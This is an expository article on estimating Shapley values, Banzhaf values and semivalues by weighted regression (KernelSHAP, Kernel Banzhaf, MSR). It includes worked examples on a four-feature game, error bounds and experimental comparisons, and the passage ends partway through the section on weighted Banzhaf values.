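# Estimating Banzhaf Values, Semivalues and Shapley Interactions by Weighted Regression

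## Coalition games, Shapley values and the KernelSHAP recipe

KernelSHAP explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature (a word of a sentence, a column of a table, a patch of an image) a number for its share of the credit for the output. These shares are estimates of Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together. Cooperative game theory studies functions that assign a value to every possible group of players. A model's prediction becomes such a function, with the features as players, once we define what the model would output with some of its features missing.

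An exact Shapley value depends on the model's output for every subset of the features, and $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets. KernelSHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* by Lundberg and Lee (2017), estimates Shapley values from a random sample of subsets. It runs the model on each sampled subset, fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs, and uses the coefficients as the estimates. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. With changes to the regression, the same method yields Banzhaf values, which weight all subsets equally, and interaction indices, which score pairs and larger groups of features.

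### A prediction as a game

A game, or value function, is a function v that assigns a number to every subset of a set $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$. The elements of N are called players, and its subsets are called coalitions. Here the players are features, and v(S) is the model's output when the input keeps only the features in S. The budget m is the number of coalitions on which an estimator evaluates v.

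Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, use a line from a film review that a classifier labels negative: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The line has nine words, so the game has 512 coalitions. The value v(S) is the log-probability of the label "negative" when the input contains only the words in S. A word's contribution depends on which other words are present. The word "not" has no sentiment on its own, so one would expect it to change v very little when added to the empty coalition, but adding it to a coalition that contains "heartwarming" reverses the meaning.

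Every value computed from the game also depends on the removal rule, which defines how absent features are handled. Chen and colleagues replace absent words with padding. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) and *SVARM-IQ* (2024), two papers on estimating interactions, each explain a DistilBERT sentiment model on film reviews, but the first masks absent words and the second deletes them, which shortens the sentence, so the same review gives two different games. By default, KernelSHAP fills in absent features from a fixed reference, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that its scores then assume the features are independent. Even a sensible rule produces odd inputs. For example, exact Shapley values for the review require the model's output on "It not heartwarming", which hardly occurs in real text.

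Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the resulting game. KernelSHAP's regression performs only the last step, the summary. It takes the game v as given, so if v is badly built, even a precise fit gives scores for the wrong function.

### Discrete derivatives and Möbius coefficients

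The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition T that lacks it is

$$\Delta_i(T) = v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T).$$

For two features i and j, the discrete derivative takes the effect of adding both and subtracts what each adds alone:

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T) - \Delta_i(T) - \Delta_j(T)$$
$$= v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

A positive value means synergy. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, give the example of latitude and longitude, which fix a location only when both are known. A negative value means redundancy: if either of two features lifts the output from 0 to 1 and the other then adds nothing, the derivative is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. At zero the two effects simply add up. The same alternating pattern defines the derivative for a group S of any size, and the number of features in S is its order:

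$$\Delta_S(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L).$$

When T is the empty coalition, this derivative is the Möbius coefficient of S, written a(S) here. Game theorists know it as the Harsanyi dividend. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes how to build it from the bottom up: start from v(S) and subtract the coefficients of all smaller subsets of S. What remains is the part of the value that appears only when every member of S is present. Adding the parts back together recovers the game,

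$$v(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} a(S),$$

so the coefficients hold the same information as v, sorted by group. There are also just as many of them, $2^n$, which is why people want shorter summaries.

A game on four features is small enough to work by hand and still has effects at three different orders. The running example is

$$v(S) = 2\cdot[\text{1 in } S] + 4\cdot[\text{1 and 2 in } S] + 12\cdot[\text{all four in } S],$$

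where a bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The empty coalition has value 0 and the full one has value 18. The Möbius coefficients stand in the formula: 2 for {1}, 4 for {1, 2}, 12 for the whole set, and zero for the other thirteen subsets. The discrete derivative of the pair {1, 2} is 6 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 4 at the empty coalition. At {3, 4} it is 18 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 16, because there the 12 comes in as well. In general $\Delta_S(T)$ is the sum of $a(S \cup A)$ over all subsets A of T. Any single interaction score for features 1 and 2 therefore has to settle how much of the 12 belongs to them, and different indices settle it differently.

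### The Shapley value

The Shapley value of feature i averages its marginal contributions, first within each coalition size and then across the sizes, each size counting equally:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{t}^{-1} \sum_{|T| = t,\; i \notin T} \Delta_i(T).$$

Adding the features one at a time and averaging the contribution of i over all possible orders gives the same number. In the running example, feature 1 contributes 2 to the empty coalition. It contributes 6, 2 and 2 to {2}, {3} and {4}, with mean 10/3, and 6, 6 and 2 to the three pairs, with mean 14/3. It contributes 18 to {2, 3, 4}. The mean of 2, 10/3, 14/3 and 18 is 7.

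Möbius coefficients give a much shorter route, because the Shapley value splits each coefficient equally among the members of its group:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{a(S)}{|S|}.$$

Feature 1 gets all of the 2, half of the 4 and a quarter of the 12, which makes 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Feature 2 gets 2 + 3 = 5. Features 3 and 4 get 3 each. The four scores add up to 18.

The equal split follows from four properties that Covert and colleagues list for the Shapley value. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅). Symmetry gives the same score to features that always contribute equally, and the dummy property gives zero to a feature that never contributes. Additivity makes a feature's score in a sum of games equal to the sum of its scores in the individual games. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) derives the split using unanimity games, in which a coalition is worth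 1 if it contains all of some group S and 0 otherwise. Features outside S never contribute, so they get zero. Members of S are interchangeable and their scores must add up to 1, so each gets 1/|S|. Every game, less its baseline v(∅), is a sum of unanimity games scaled by its Möbius coefficients, so by additivity each feature's score is the sum of its equal shares of those coefficients.

*Beyond Shapley Values* describes a family of rules, the Harsanyi set, that split each coefficient among the group's members using any non-negative weights that sum to one. All of these rules are efficient, so efficiency alone does not force an equal split. A user could give most of the 12 to feature 4, and the attributions would still sum to 18.

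### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP approximates the game by an additive function $\beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i$. LIME, an earlier explanation method, already fitted such functions to a model's outputs on altered inputs, with weights that its designers had chosen by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee looked for the weights that make the coefficients equal to the Shapley values. The Shapley kernel does it, and it depends only on the size of the coalition:

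$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

Lundberg and Lee did not know at first that econometrics already had an equivalent formulation, which they note in their paper. *shapr* (2025), the paper behind an R and Python package for Shapley values, credits Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau (1988) alongside them. In *KernelSHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) write the weight as $1/\binom{n-2}{|S|-1}$, which is n times the KernelSHAP weight and gives the same solution.

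The kernel gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so the fit has to match $v$ exactly on both. This fixes $\beta_0 = v(\varnothing)$ and imposes the efficiency constraint $\sum_i \beta_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Some implementations, including *shapr*, replace the infinite weights with a large constant such as a million.

1. Evaluate the model on the empty and the full coalition.
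2. Draw further coalitions at random, with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel.
3. Evaluate the model on each of them under the chosen removal rule.
4. Fit the additive function to these values by least squares, subject to the efficiency constraint.
5. Read off the coefficients as the estimated Shapley values.

Step 2 samples coalitions with probability proportional to their kernel weight, so step 4 can weight all draws equally. Applying the kernel again would count it twice. For the running example, the table compares the additive function with coefficients 7, 5, 3 and 3 to the true values.

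| Coalition | v | Kernel weight | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | constraint | 0 |
| {1} | 2 | 1/4 | 7 |
| {2} | 0 | 1/4 | 5 |
| {3} or {4} | 0 | 1/4 | 3 |
| {1, 2} | 6 | 1/8 | 12 |
| {1, 3} or {1, 4} | 2 | 1/8 | 10 |
| {2, 3} or {2, 4} | 0 | 1/8 | 8 |
| {3, 4} | 0 | 1/8 | 6 |
| {1, 2, 3} or {1, 2, 4} | 6 | 1/4 | 15 |
| {1, 3, 4} | 2 | 1/4 | 13 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 0 | 1/4 | 11 |
| all four | 18 | constraint | 18 |

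The fit overshoots on every coalition between the empty and full ones, because an additive function cannot add 12 units only when the last feature joins. It is still the best additive fit under these weights, which can be checked from the table. The difference between v and the fit, multiplied by the weight and summed over all coalitions that contain feature 1, is −11.25. The sum is the same for features 2, 3 and 4. If the sums differed, moving some credit from one feature to another would reduce the error.

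On a sample, the solution has a closed form. Write each sampled coalition as a vector z of zeros and ones. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, define $\hat A$ as the average of $zz^\top$ and $\hat b$ as the average of $z\,(v(z) - v(\varnothing))$, and obtain

$$\hat\beta = \hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\hat b - v(N) + v(\varnothing)}{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right).$$

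The matrix is only n by n. Every coalition helps determine all n coefficients, and Lundberg and Lee found that estimating them jointly needs fewer model evaluations than sampling each feature's marginal contributions separately.

In the running example, a budget of six covers the empty and full coalitions and the four single features. The fit then returns 6, 4, 4 and 4, which has the right total but gives features 3 and 4 too much. Adding the four coalitions of size three raises the budget to ten, and the fit returns the exact values, 7, 5, 3 and 3, even though the six pairs are not evaluated. This is partly luck, because the game's only coefficient above order 2 treats all four features alike. A coefficient on {1, 2, 3}, for example, would have left an error.

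The coalitions of size three are the complements of the single features, and Covert and Lee recommend always evaluating a coalition's complement along with it. This reduced the variance of the estimates in their experiments. They also prove that KernelSHAP is consistent, meaning that its estimates converge to the exact Shapley values as the sample grows. If every coalition is evaluated and weighted by the kernel, the regression gives the exact values. It is harder to establish whether KernelSHAP is unbiased at a finite budget, because $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ come from the same draws. Covert and Lee therefore built a provably unbiased version that replaces $\hat A$ with the exact expected matrix. Over 250 runs on one prediction from a census income data set, the original had almost no bias and clearly lower variance than the unbiased version, and they recommend the original.

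One can change the recipe in three places. The first is the weights on coalitions. If every coalition has the same weight and the efficiency constraint is dropped, the coefficients become Banzhaf values. The second is the set of columns. KernelSHAP's regression has a row for each coalition and a column for each feature, with a 1 where the coalition contains the feature. A further column for the pair {1, 2}, with a 1 only where both are present, would let the fit capture the 4 that the additive function has to spread over features 1 and 2. The third is the target, the quantity one takes from the finished fit. The scores may be the coefficients themselves or may be computed from them, so a regression with columns for pairs can still be used to estimate only the Shapley values of single features.

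## Banzhaf values as an ordinary least squares fit

Without its coalition weights and efficiency constraint, KernelSHAP's regression becomes ordinary least squares and returns the Banzhaf value. This value comes from the study of voting power. Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946, John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1964, and James Coleman did so again in 1971, according to *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022), a paper on valuing training data.

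### Definition and the running example

The Banzhaf value of feature i is its average marginal contribution, with every coalition counting equally:

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \Delta_i(T).$$

The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight. Under the Banzhaf value, a size weighs as much as it has coalitions, so the middle sizes dominate. For feature 1 in the running example:

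| Size of T | Coalitions of that size | Mean marginal contribution | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 3 | 10/3 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 3 | 14/3 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 1 | 18 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The Shapley weights give 7 and the Banzhaf weights give 5.5. The gap comes mostly from the last row, where feature 1 completes the full set and adds the 12.

Möbius coefficients again give a shorter route. Feature 1's marginal contribution to T picks up the coefficient a(S) only if T already contains the other members of S, and that holds for one coalition in $2^{|S|-1}$. Hence

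$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{a(S)}{2^{|S|-1}}.$$

Feature 1 gets 2 + 4/2 + 12/8 = 5.5, feature 2 gets 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and features 3 and 4 get 1.5 each. The four scores add up to 12, but the full coalition is worth 18, so efficiency fails. The features in a group of size $s$ together receive a fraction $s/2^{s-1}$ of the group's coefficient. This is all of it for single features and pairs, three quarters for a group of three, half for a group of four and about 2% for a group of ten. In the example, the missing 6 is the undistributed half of the four-feature group's coefficient of 12.

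The Banzhaf value instead has a property called 2-efficiency, which Covert and colleagues describe as immunity to merging. If two players merge into one, the new player's Banzhaf value equals the sum of the two old ones. In the example, merging features 3 and 4 means the 12 belongs to a group of three, so the new player's Banzhaf value is 12/4 = 3, which equals 1.5 + 1.5. Its Shapley value is 12/3 = 4, although the two features' Shapley values were 3 each and summed to 6. 2-efficiency may matter when the division into features is arbitrary, as when a tokenizer splits one word into two pieces. Efficiency matters more to someone who wants to read the scores as shares of the prediction.

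Since $\psi_i$ is an average of differences, it also equals the mean of v over the coalitions that contain i, minus the mean over those that do not. For feature 2 these means are 4.5 and 1. RISE, a method for explaining image classifiers, reports only the first mean, as Covert and colleagues point out. On the running example it would score the features 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 and 3.5. The scores for features 3 and 4 are too high because they include credit for whatever else is in the coalition.

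### Why the regression returns Banzhaf values

In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) prove in a few lines that the vector of Banzhaf values is the x that minimises $\|Ax - b\|^2$. The matrix A has a row for each of the $2^n$ coalitions and a column for each feature. Its entry for coalition S and feature i is +1/2 if i is in S and −1/2 if it is not. The vector b contains the value v(S) of each coalition.

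The minimiser is $(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top b$, so the first job is $A^\top A$. Take two different features i and j. In half of the rows both are present or both absent, and the product of their entries is +1/4. In the other half one is present without the other, and the product is −1/4. The sum is zero, so the columns are orthogonal. The product of a column with itself is 1/4 in each of the $2^n$ rows, which makes $2^{n-2}$. Therefore

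$$A^\top A = 2^{n-2} I,$$

and inverting the matrix amounts to dividing by $2^{n-2}$. The i-th entry of the solution is

$$\frac{1}{2^{n-2}} \cdot \frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_{S \ni i} v(S) - \sum_{S \not\ni i} v(S)\Big) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \Delta_i(T) = \psi_i.$$

In the running example, the values of the coalitions with feature 1 sum to 44 and those without it sum to 0. Half the difference is 22, and 22/4 = 5.5.

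This regression has no intercept and needs none. Each column of A has equal numbers of +1/2 and −1/2 entries, so a column of ones is orthogonal to all of them, and adding it does not change the other coefficients. The intercept would be the mean of v, which is 2.75 in the example. If the columns instead held zeros and ones, as in KernelSHAP, the regression would need an intercept to recover the Banzhaf values. Without one, the fit gives 4.2, 2.2, 0.2 and 0.2.

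With the intercept, the Banzhaf fit predicts 5.75 for {1, 2}, close to the true value of 6, but only 8.75 for the full coalition, whose true value is 18. KernelSHAP's fit matches the full coalition exactly but predicts 12 for {1, 2}.

### Who proved it first

Liu and colleagues present the formulation as new but mention two predecessors. A 1998 paper by Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo contains a regression that yields Banzhaf values only up to an unknown constant added to all of them. According to Liu and colleagues, Hammer and Holzman's 1992 result holds only when v is binary and monotone, as in a vote that either passes or fails and that an extra supporter can never cause to fail.

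Covert and colleagues read the same paper differently four years before *Kernel Banzhaf*. They credited Hammer and Holzman with the result that equal weights on all coalitions give Banzhaf values, and added their own proof, which covers every game. They use columns of zeros and ones with an intercept, insert the Banzhaf values into the least-squares objective, and check that every partial derivative is zero. Since the objective is convex, this is the minimum. Wang and Jia also cite Hammer and Holzman for the general statement that the Banzhaf value is the best linear approximation in squared error. The title of the 1992 paper, *Approximations of pseudo-Boolean functions*, fits this reading, because a pseudo-Boolean function is any real-valued function of zeros and ones, and every game can be written as one.

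So the theorem was not new in 2024, even on the narrow reading of Hammer and Holzman. The remark about the column of ones is enough to get from Covert and colleagues' version to the one with ±1/2. Three members of the Kernel Banzhaf team, Witter, Liu and Musco, have since changed the attribution. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), they cite Hammer and Holzman for the regression and don't mention a restriction.

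*Kernel Banzhaf*'s contribution is a sampling algorithm for general games with an error guarantee. The algorithm is closely related to datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. Datamodels are linear regressions that predict a model's output from the examples it was trained on. Wang and Jia note that a datamodel's coefficients are the Banzhaf values if each example enters the training set with probability 1/2 and the regression has no regularisation.

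### The algorithm and its complementary pairs

Kernel Banzhaf solves the regression on a sample of the rows:

1. Draw a coalition S by flipping a fair coin for each feature.
2. Add the complement of S to the sample.
3. Repeat until the sample holds m coalitions, and evaluate v on each.
4. Write each coalition as a row of +1/2 and −1/2 entries, and fit the values by least squares, without weights, intercept or constraint.
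5. Read off the coefficients as the estimated Banzhaf values.

Besides reducing variance, sampling each coalition S together with its complement keeps the average level of v out of the coefficients. The complement's row is the row of S with every sign flipped, so every column of the sample sums to zero. The column of ones is then orthogonal to the sampled columns, as it is in the full matrix. Without pairs, if feature 3 happened to appear in 60% of the sampled rows, its coefficient would include some of that average level.

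The cancellation goes further. For a row a and its complement −a, the two squared errors add up to

$$2\left(a^\top x - \frac{v(S) - v(N \setminus S)}{2}\right)^2 + \text{a constant},$$

so the paired fit depends only on the differences between a coalition and its complement. Any part of v that takes the same value on both drops out. This covers the constant, and it also covers the product of two centred features, because flipping both signs leaves a product unchanged. A game with no Möbius coefficients above order 2 therefore gives exact Banzhaf values as soon as the sampled rows have rank n, even though its pair effects are not additive.

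The running example has one coefficient above order 2, the 12 on all four features. If the budget of eight coalitions goes to the four single features and their complements, the fit returns 4, 2, 0 and 0. These are the Banzhaf values of the game without the 12, since none of these coalitions contains all four features. Adding the empty and full coalitions raises the budget to ten and makes the fit exact, at 5.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5. This exactness is partly luck, as it is for KernelSHAP at the same budget.

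Sampling takes little time, and solving the regression takes on the order of $mn^2$ steps. Liu and colleagues measured running times and found that evaluating $v$ takes up most of the time, so the budget is a fair measure of the total.

### Fitting against maximum sample reuse

Before Kernel Banzhaf, estimators for general games were Monte Carlo averages. The simplest draws marginal contributions for one feature at a time, and an evaluation made for feature 1 then helps no other feature. Wang and Jia proposed maximum sample reuse, or MSR, which applies the difference of averages to a single uniform sample:

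$$\hat\psi_i = \text{mean of } v \text{ over sampled } S \ni i \;-\; \text{mean of } v \text{ over sampled } S \not\ni i.$$

Each evaluation now contributes to the estimate for every feature. Wang and Jia prove that this method needs fewer evaluations, by a factor of n, than estimating one feature at a time to bring the largest error over all features below a given level. They also prove that no other semivalue in their family can be written as such a difference of two means, whatever distribution the coalitions are drawn from.

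MSR can give nonzero scores to features that have no effect. In the game formed by the first term of the running example, v(S) = 2 if S contains feature 1 and 0 otherwise, so only feature 1 matters. If we sample {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1} and their complements, features 1 and 2 are either both present or both absent in six of the eight coalitions. The mean value is 1.5 with feature 2 and 0.5 without it, so MSR gives feature 2 a score of 1. It gives features 3 and 4 a score of −1 each, because they tend to be absent when feature 1 is present. Regression on the same eight coalitions returns 2, 0, 0 and 0, because it adjusts each feature's coefficient for the presence of the others.

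Over all coalitions, the columns of the design matrix are orthogonal, so MSR and the regression agree. In a sample, the columns are slightly correlated. The regression uses the inverse of the sample's Gram matrix, while MSR on a paired sample in effect uses the inverse of the expected Gram matrix. This substitution increases the variance, as it does in Covert and Lee's unbiased variant of KernelSHAP.

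Witter and colleagues describe the difference in terms of variance. The error of a regression estimator scales with the squared residuals, where a residual is the part of v that the linear function misses. The error scales with the squared marginal contributions in the one-at-a-time method, and with the squared values of v in MSR. For the difference of means above, a constant added to v cancels between the two means, so the error depends on the spread of v, including all the spread caused by other features.

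The regression is exact on additive games only if it uses complementary pairs or an intercept column. An additive game with v(∅) = 0 has a non-zero average, which the ±1/2 columns alone cannot represent.

### The error guarantee and the term γ

Liu and colleagues prove that uniform sampling is the right choice for this regression. Its leverage scores, which measure how much a single row can influence the fit, all equal $n/2^n$, so no coalition deserves a higher probability than another. Their Theorem 3.2 then states that with

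$$m = O\!\left(n \log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\delta\epsilon}\right)$$

evaluations, the estimate $\tilde\psi$ satisfies, with probability 1 − δ,

$$\|A\tilde\psi - b\|^2 \le (1+\epsilon)\,\|A\psi - b\|^2.$$

The sampled fit is almost as good on the full set of coalitions as the best possible fit. A known lower bound for this kind of regression implies that only the logarithmic factor could be improved.

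Users care about the error in the scores, and Corollary 3.3 supplies it. The residual of the best fit is orthogonal to the columns of A, so by Pythagoras the excess error of the sampled fit is exactly $\|A(\tilde\psi - \psi)\|^2$. Because $A^\top A = 2^{n-2}I$, this is $2^{n-2}\|\tilde\psi - \psi\|^2$. It follows that

$$\|\tilde\psi - \psi\|^2 \le \epsilon\gamma\,\|\psi\|^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\|A\psi - b\|^2}{\|A\psi\|^2}.$$

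In absolute terms, the squared error is at most 4ε times the mean squared residual. The corresponding bounds for the one-at-a-time method and for MSR depend on the largest value of v(S)² over all coalitions, which is usually much greater than the mean squared residual.

γ only partly measures how close v is to an additive function, which is how Liu and colleagues describe it. A has no intercept column, so the average level of v also counts as residual. In the running example γ is 260/188, or about 1.4, and 121 of the 260 comes from the mean of 2.75. Adding 100 to every value of the game raises γ to about 900 but does not change the estimates from paired sampling. An additive game in which each of 100 features adds 1 to a baseline of zero has γ = 100, even though the paired algorithm solves it exactly.

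In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the median γ was around 100 on the data sets small enough for them to compute it. Guaranteeing a relative squared error of 0.01 would then require ε = 0.0001, and so thousands of evaluations per feature. The measured errors are far smaller at 20 evaluations per feature, so the guarantee is a poor guide to the budget needed.

### Measured accuracy

The main experiment explains predictions of XGBoost models, which are sums of decision trees, on eight tabular data sets. An exact algorithm can compute Banzhaf values for trees, so the true scores are available even with 241 features. Each estimator had a budget of m = 20n. The table gives the median over 50 runs of the relative squared error, $\|\tilde\psi - \psi\|^2/\|\psi\|^2$.

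| Data set | Features | One-at-a-time Monte Carlo | MSR | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| Adult (census income) | 14 | 0.0116 | 0.0482 | 0.0006 |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 0.0169 | 0.0512 | 0.0012 |
| German Credit | 20 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 |
| NHANES (mortality) | 79 | 0.0019 | 0.0496 | below 0.0001 |
| BRCA (breast cancer) | 100 | 0.0114 | 0.0533 | 0.0005 |
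| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| TUANDROMD (Android malware) | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

On Communities and Crime, Kernel Banzhaf's error is about 15 times lower than Monte Carlo's and almost 70 times lower than MSR's. The Diabetes row matters little in practice, because one could evaluate all 256 coalitions of its eight features.

The errors in the MSR column are nearly constant, between 0.037 and 0.055, and a short calculation explains why. On a purely additive game, each feature's MSR estimate includes a random fraction, with variance of about 1/m, of every other feature's effect. Summed over the features, the expected relative squared error is (n − 1)/m, which is just under 0.05 at m = 20n. Most of MSR's error on these data sets is therefore the error it would make on an additive game, and a linear fit removes exactly that part.

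If non-additive behaviour had produced a γ of 100, MSR's error would have been nearer 5 than 0.05, so that γ more likely came from the average level of the models' outputs. The games must have been close to additive, which is where a linear fit has its greatest advantage. Near-additivity also favours one-at-a-time sampling over MSR, because in an additive game a feature's marginal contribution is the same whichever other features are present. In a small test with ten training examples as players, however, Wang and Jia had found that MSR's error fell much faster than that of one-at-a-time sampling.

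Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with small neural networks on four data sets of up to 20 features, and Kernel Banzhaf again had the lowest error. It also ranked the top fifth of the features best overall, but plain Monte Carlo ranked the full set of features more accurately. This is because many Banzhaf values are close to zero, and a feature that has no effect on the model's output has a marginal contribution of exactly zero in every Monte Carlo draw. A regression gives such a feature a small non-zero value.

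All of this evidence comes from the method's designers, including the 2025 paper by Witter and colleagues, whose three authors all worked on Kernel Banzhaf. A comparison by another group on strongly non-additive games would be more useful than tests on more tabular data sets.

### Are Banzhaf values more robust to noise?

The usual argument for preferring Banzhaf to Shapley values is that they are more robust to noise in v, and it comes mainly from Wang and Jia. Their players are training examples, and v(S) is the test accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. Training a neural network involves random choices, so two runs on the same S give different accuracies. Wang and Jia ask how much of this noise a semivalue can tolerate before it ranks two examples in the wrong order.

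Their definition starts with pairs of players that the noiseless game separates clearly. Players i and j are τ-distinguishable if swapping j for i raises v by at least τ on average, at every coalition size. The safety margin is the smallest perturbation that reverses the ranking of at least one such pair in at least one such game, where the size of a perturbation is its Euclidean length over all $2^n$ values of v. Wang and Jia derive these margins:

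- leave-one-out, which scores a player by v(N) − v(N \ {i}): τ
- Shapley: $\tau (n-1)\big/\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n-2}{k-1}^{-1}}$
- Banzhaf: $\tau\, 2^{n/2-1}$, the largest margin of any semivalue

With four players, Shapley has 1.90τ and Banzhaf 2τ. With twenty, the figures are about 13τ and 512τ. The reason is simple enough. An adversary with a limited amount of noise would spend it on the coalitions with the highest weights, and equal weights leave no such weak point. (The constants appear to be too large by a factor of √2. For leave-one-out, moving each of the two relevant values by τ/2 already produces a tie, and that perturbation has length τ/√2. The factor is the same for every semivalue, so the order stands.)

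The theorem has limits, some of which Wang and Jia state. It assumes worst-case noise, whereas the noise in a training run is not chosen to reverse rankings. The Banzhaf value is also not the only maximiser, since any semivalue whose weights for neighbouring sizes add up to a constant does equally well. The others would have to treat odd and even sizes differently, though, and Wang and Jia see no natural reason to do that.

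A more serious limit is that the margin applies only to exact values. With twenty players, an exact Banzhaf value averages the noise over about a million evaluations, which is where the 512 comes from. An estimate from a few hundred evaluations averages the noise over only those, so the exponential advantage does not apply to estimates. Wang and Jia deliberately chose exact values because a margin for estimates would depend on the estimator as well as the semivalue.

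Like the theorem, the experiments favor Banzhaf values, but not in every case. Wang and Jia valued 20 CIFAR10 images in five runs that differed only in the training seed. The average rank correlation between runs, where 1 means the same order every time, was 0.856 for Banzhaf values, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out. They also flipped 10% of the labels in 13 data sets and searched for the flipped examples among the lowest-valued ones. Banzhaf values had the higher detection score on eight data sets and tied with Shapley values on one. Shapley values were better on the other four, including credit-card fraud (0.65 to 0.47) and Wind (0.57 to 0.36). When the values served as sampling weights for training, Banzhaf values were ahead or tied on every data set, usually ahead by about one percentage point.

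Robustness to noise matters for feature attribution only when v(S) is noisy. A fixed model with a fixed replacement for absent features returns the same v(S) every time, so its evaluations have no noise. Noise arises when absent features take random values from the data and v(S) is an average over a few draws. Liu and colleagues simulated this by adding Gaussian noise to every evaluation. Kernel Banzhaf had the lowest error at low noise levels, but MSR and the unpaired fit caught up with it as the noise grew. One-at-a-time Monte Carlo was worst throughout because each of its differences contains two noisy terms. The test compared only estimators of the same Banzhaf values, so it doesn't show whether Shapley values would have fared worse.

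### Coalitions of half the features

Weighting all coalitions equally puts most of the total weight on those that contain about half the features. The size of a uniformly drawn coalition follows a binomial distribution with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. In the Communities and Crime dataset, which has 101 features, about 95% of all coalitions contain between 41 and 60 features. KernelSHAP draws nearly 60% of its coalitions from those with at most 10 or at least 91 features, which a uniform draw will practically never produce.

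One can object that a Banzhaf value describes how the model treats half-empty inputs. In the nine-word film review, 420 of the 512 coalitions keep between three and six words, and most of these are not sentences. If the removal rule produces odd inputs, the Banzhaf value averages over the oddest of them. It also gives almost no weight to effects that need most of the input. Suppose the 12 in the running example required twenty features to be present together. It would add 0.6 to each feature's Shapley value but only about 0.00002 to its Banzhaf value. No sampling scheme can fix this, because it is a property of the exact value.

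The objection is weaker for training data, because half of a data set is still an ordinary data set and a model trained on it is an ordinary model. For features, its strength depends on what the user wants to know. A user who asks why the model gave a particular output for a complete input has reason to care about coalitions near the full one. Weighted Banzhaf values partly address this by keeping each feature with a probability other than 1/2, and the wider family of semivalues allows any weighting by coalition size.

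## Semivalues: regression for other weightings of coalition size

The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, and the Shapley value weights all coalition sizes equally. A semivalue allows other weightings by size. It gives a weight $w_t$ to every coalition of size t and averages feature i's marginal contributions accordingly:

$$\theta_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_{|T|}\, \Delta_i(T), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{t} w_t = 1.$$

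Game theorists use a stricter definition, which goes back to Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1981). It requires the weights to come from one probability distribution μ on the interval from 0 to 1:

$$w_t = \int_0^1 p^t (1-p)^{n-1-t}\, d\mu(p).$$

A semivalue is the average amount that feature i adds when a probability p is drawn from μ and each of the other features is kept with probability p. A uniform μ gives the Shapley value, and a μ that always returns 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value. The stricter definition rules out a few unusual weightings, such as one that counts only coalitions of exactly half the features, but it ensures that adding a feature that does nothing leaves all the other scores unchanged.

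The Möbius formula for the Banzhaf value carries over, with the factor $1/2^{|S|-1}$ replaced by the average of $p^{|S|-1}$ over μ:

$$\theta_i = \sum_{S \ni i} a(S) \int_0^1 p^{|S|-1}\, d\mu(p).$$

Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, use this formula to compute exact semivalues for artificial games with up to 256 players.

### Weighted Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values

The weighted Banzhaf value fixes p at a single number. At p = 0.8, each member of a pair receives 0.8 of the pair's coefficient, and each member of a group of four receives 0.8³ = 0.512 of the group's coefficient. In the running example, feature 1 gets 2 + 3.2 + 6.144 = 11.344, feature 2 gets 3.2 + 6.144 = 9.344, and features 3 and 4 get 6.144 each. Most of the increase over the ordinary Banzhaf scores comes from the coefficient of 12, which a feature adds only when it joins the other three. The coalition of those three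 has weight 0.125 at p = 0.5 and 0.512 at p = 0.8.

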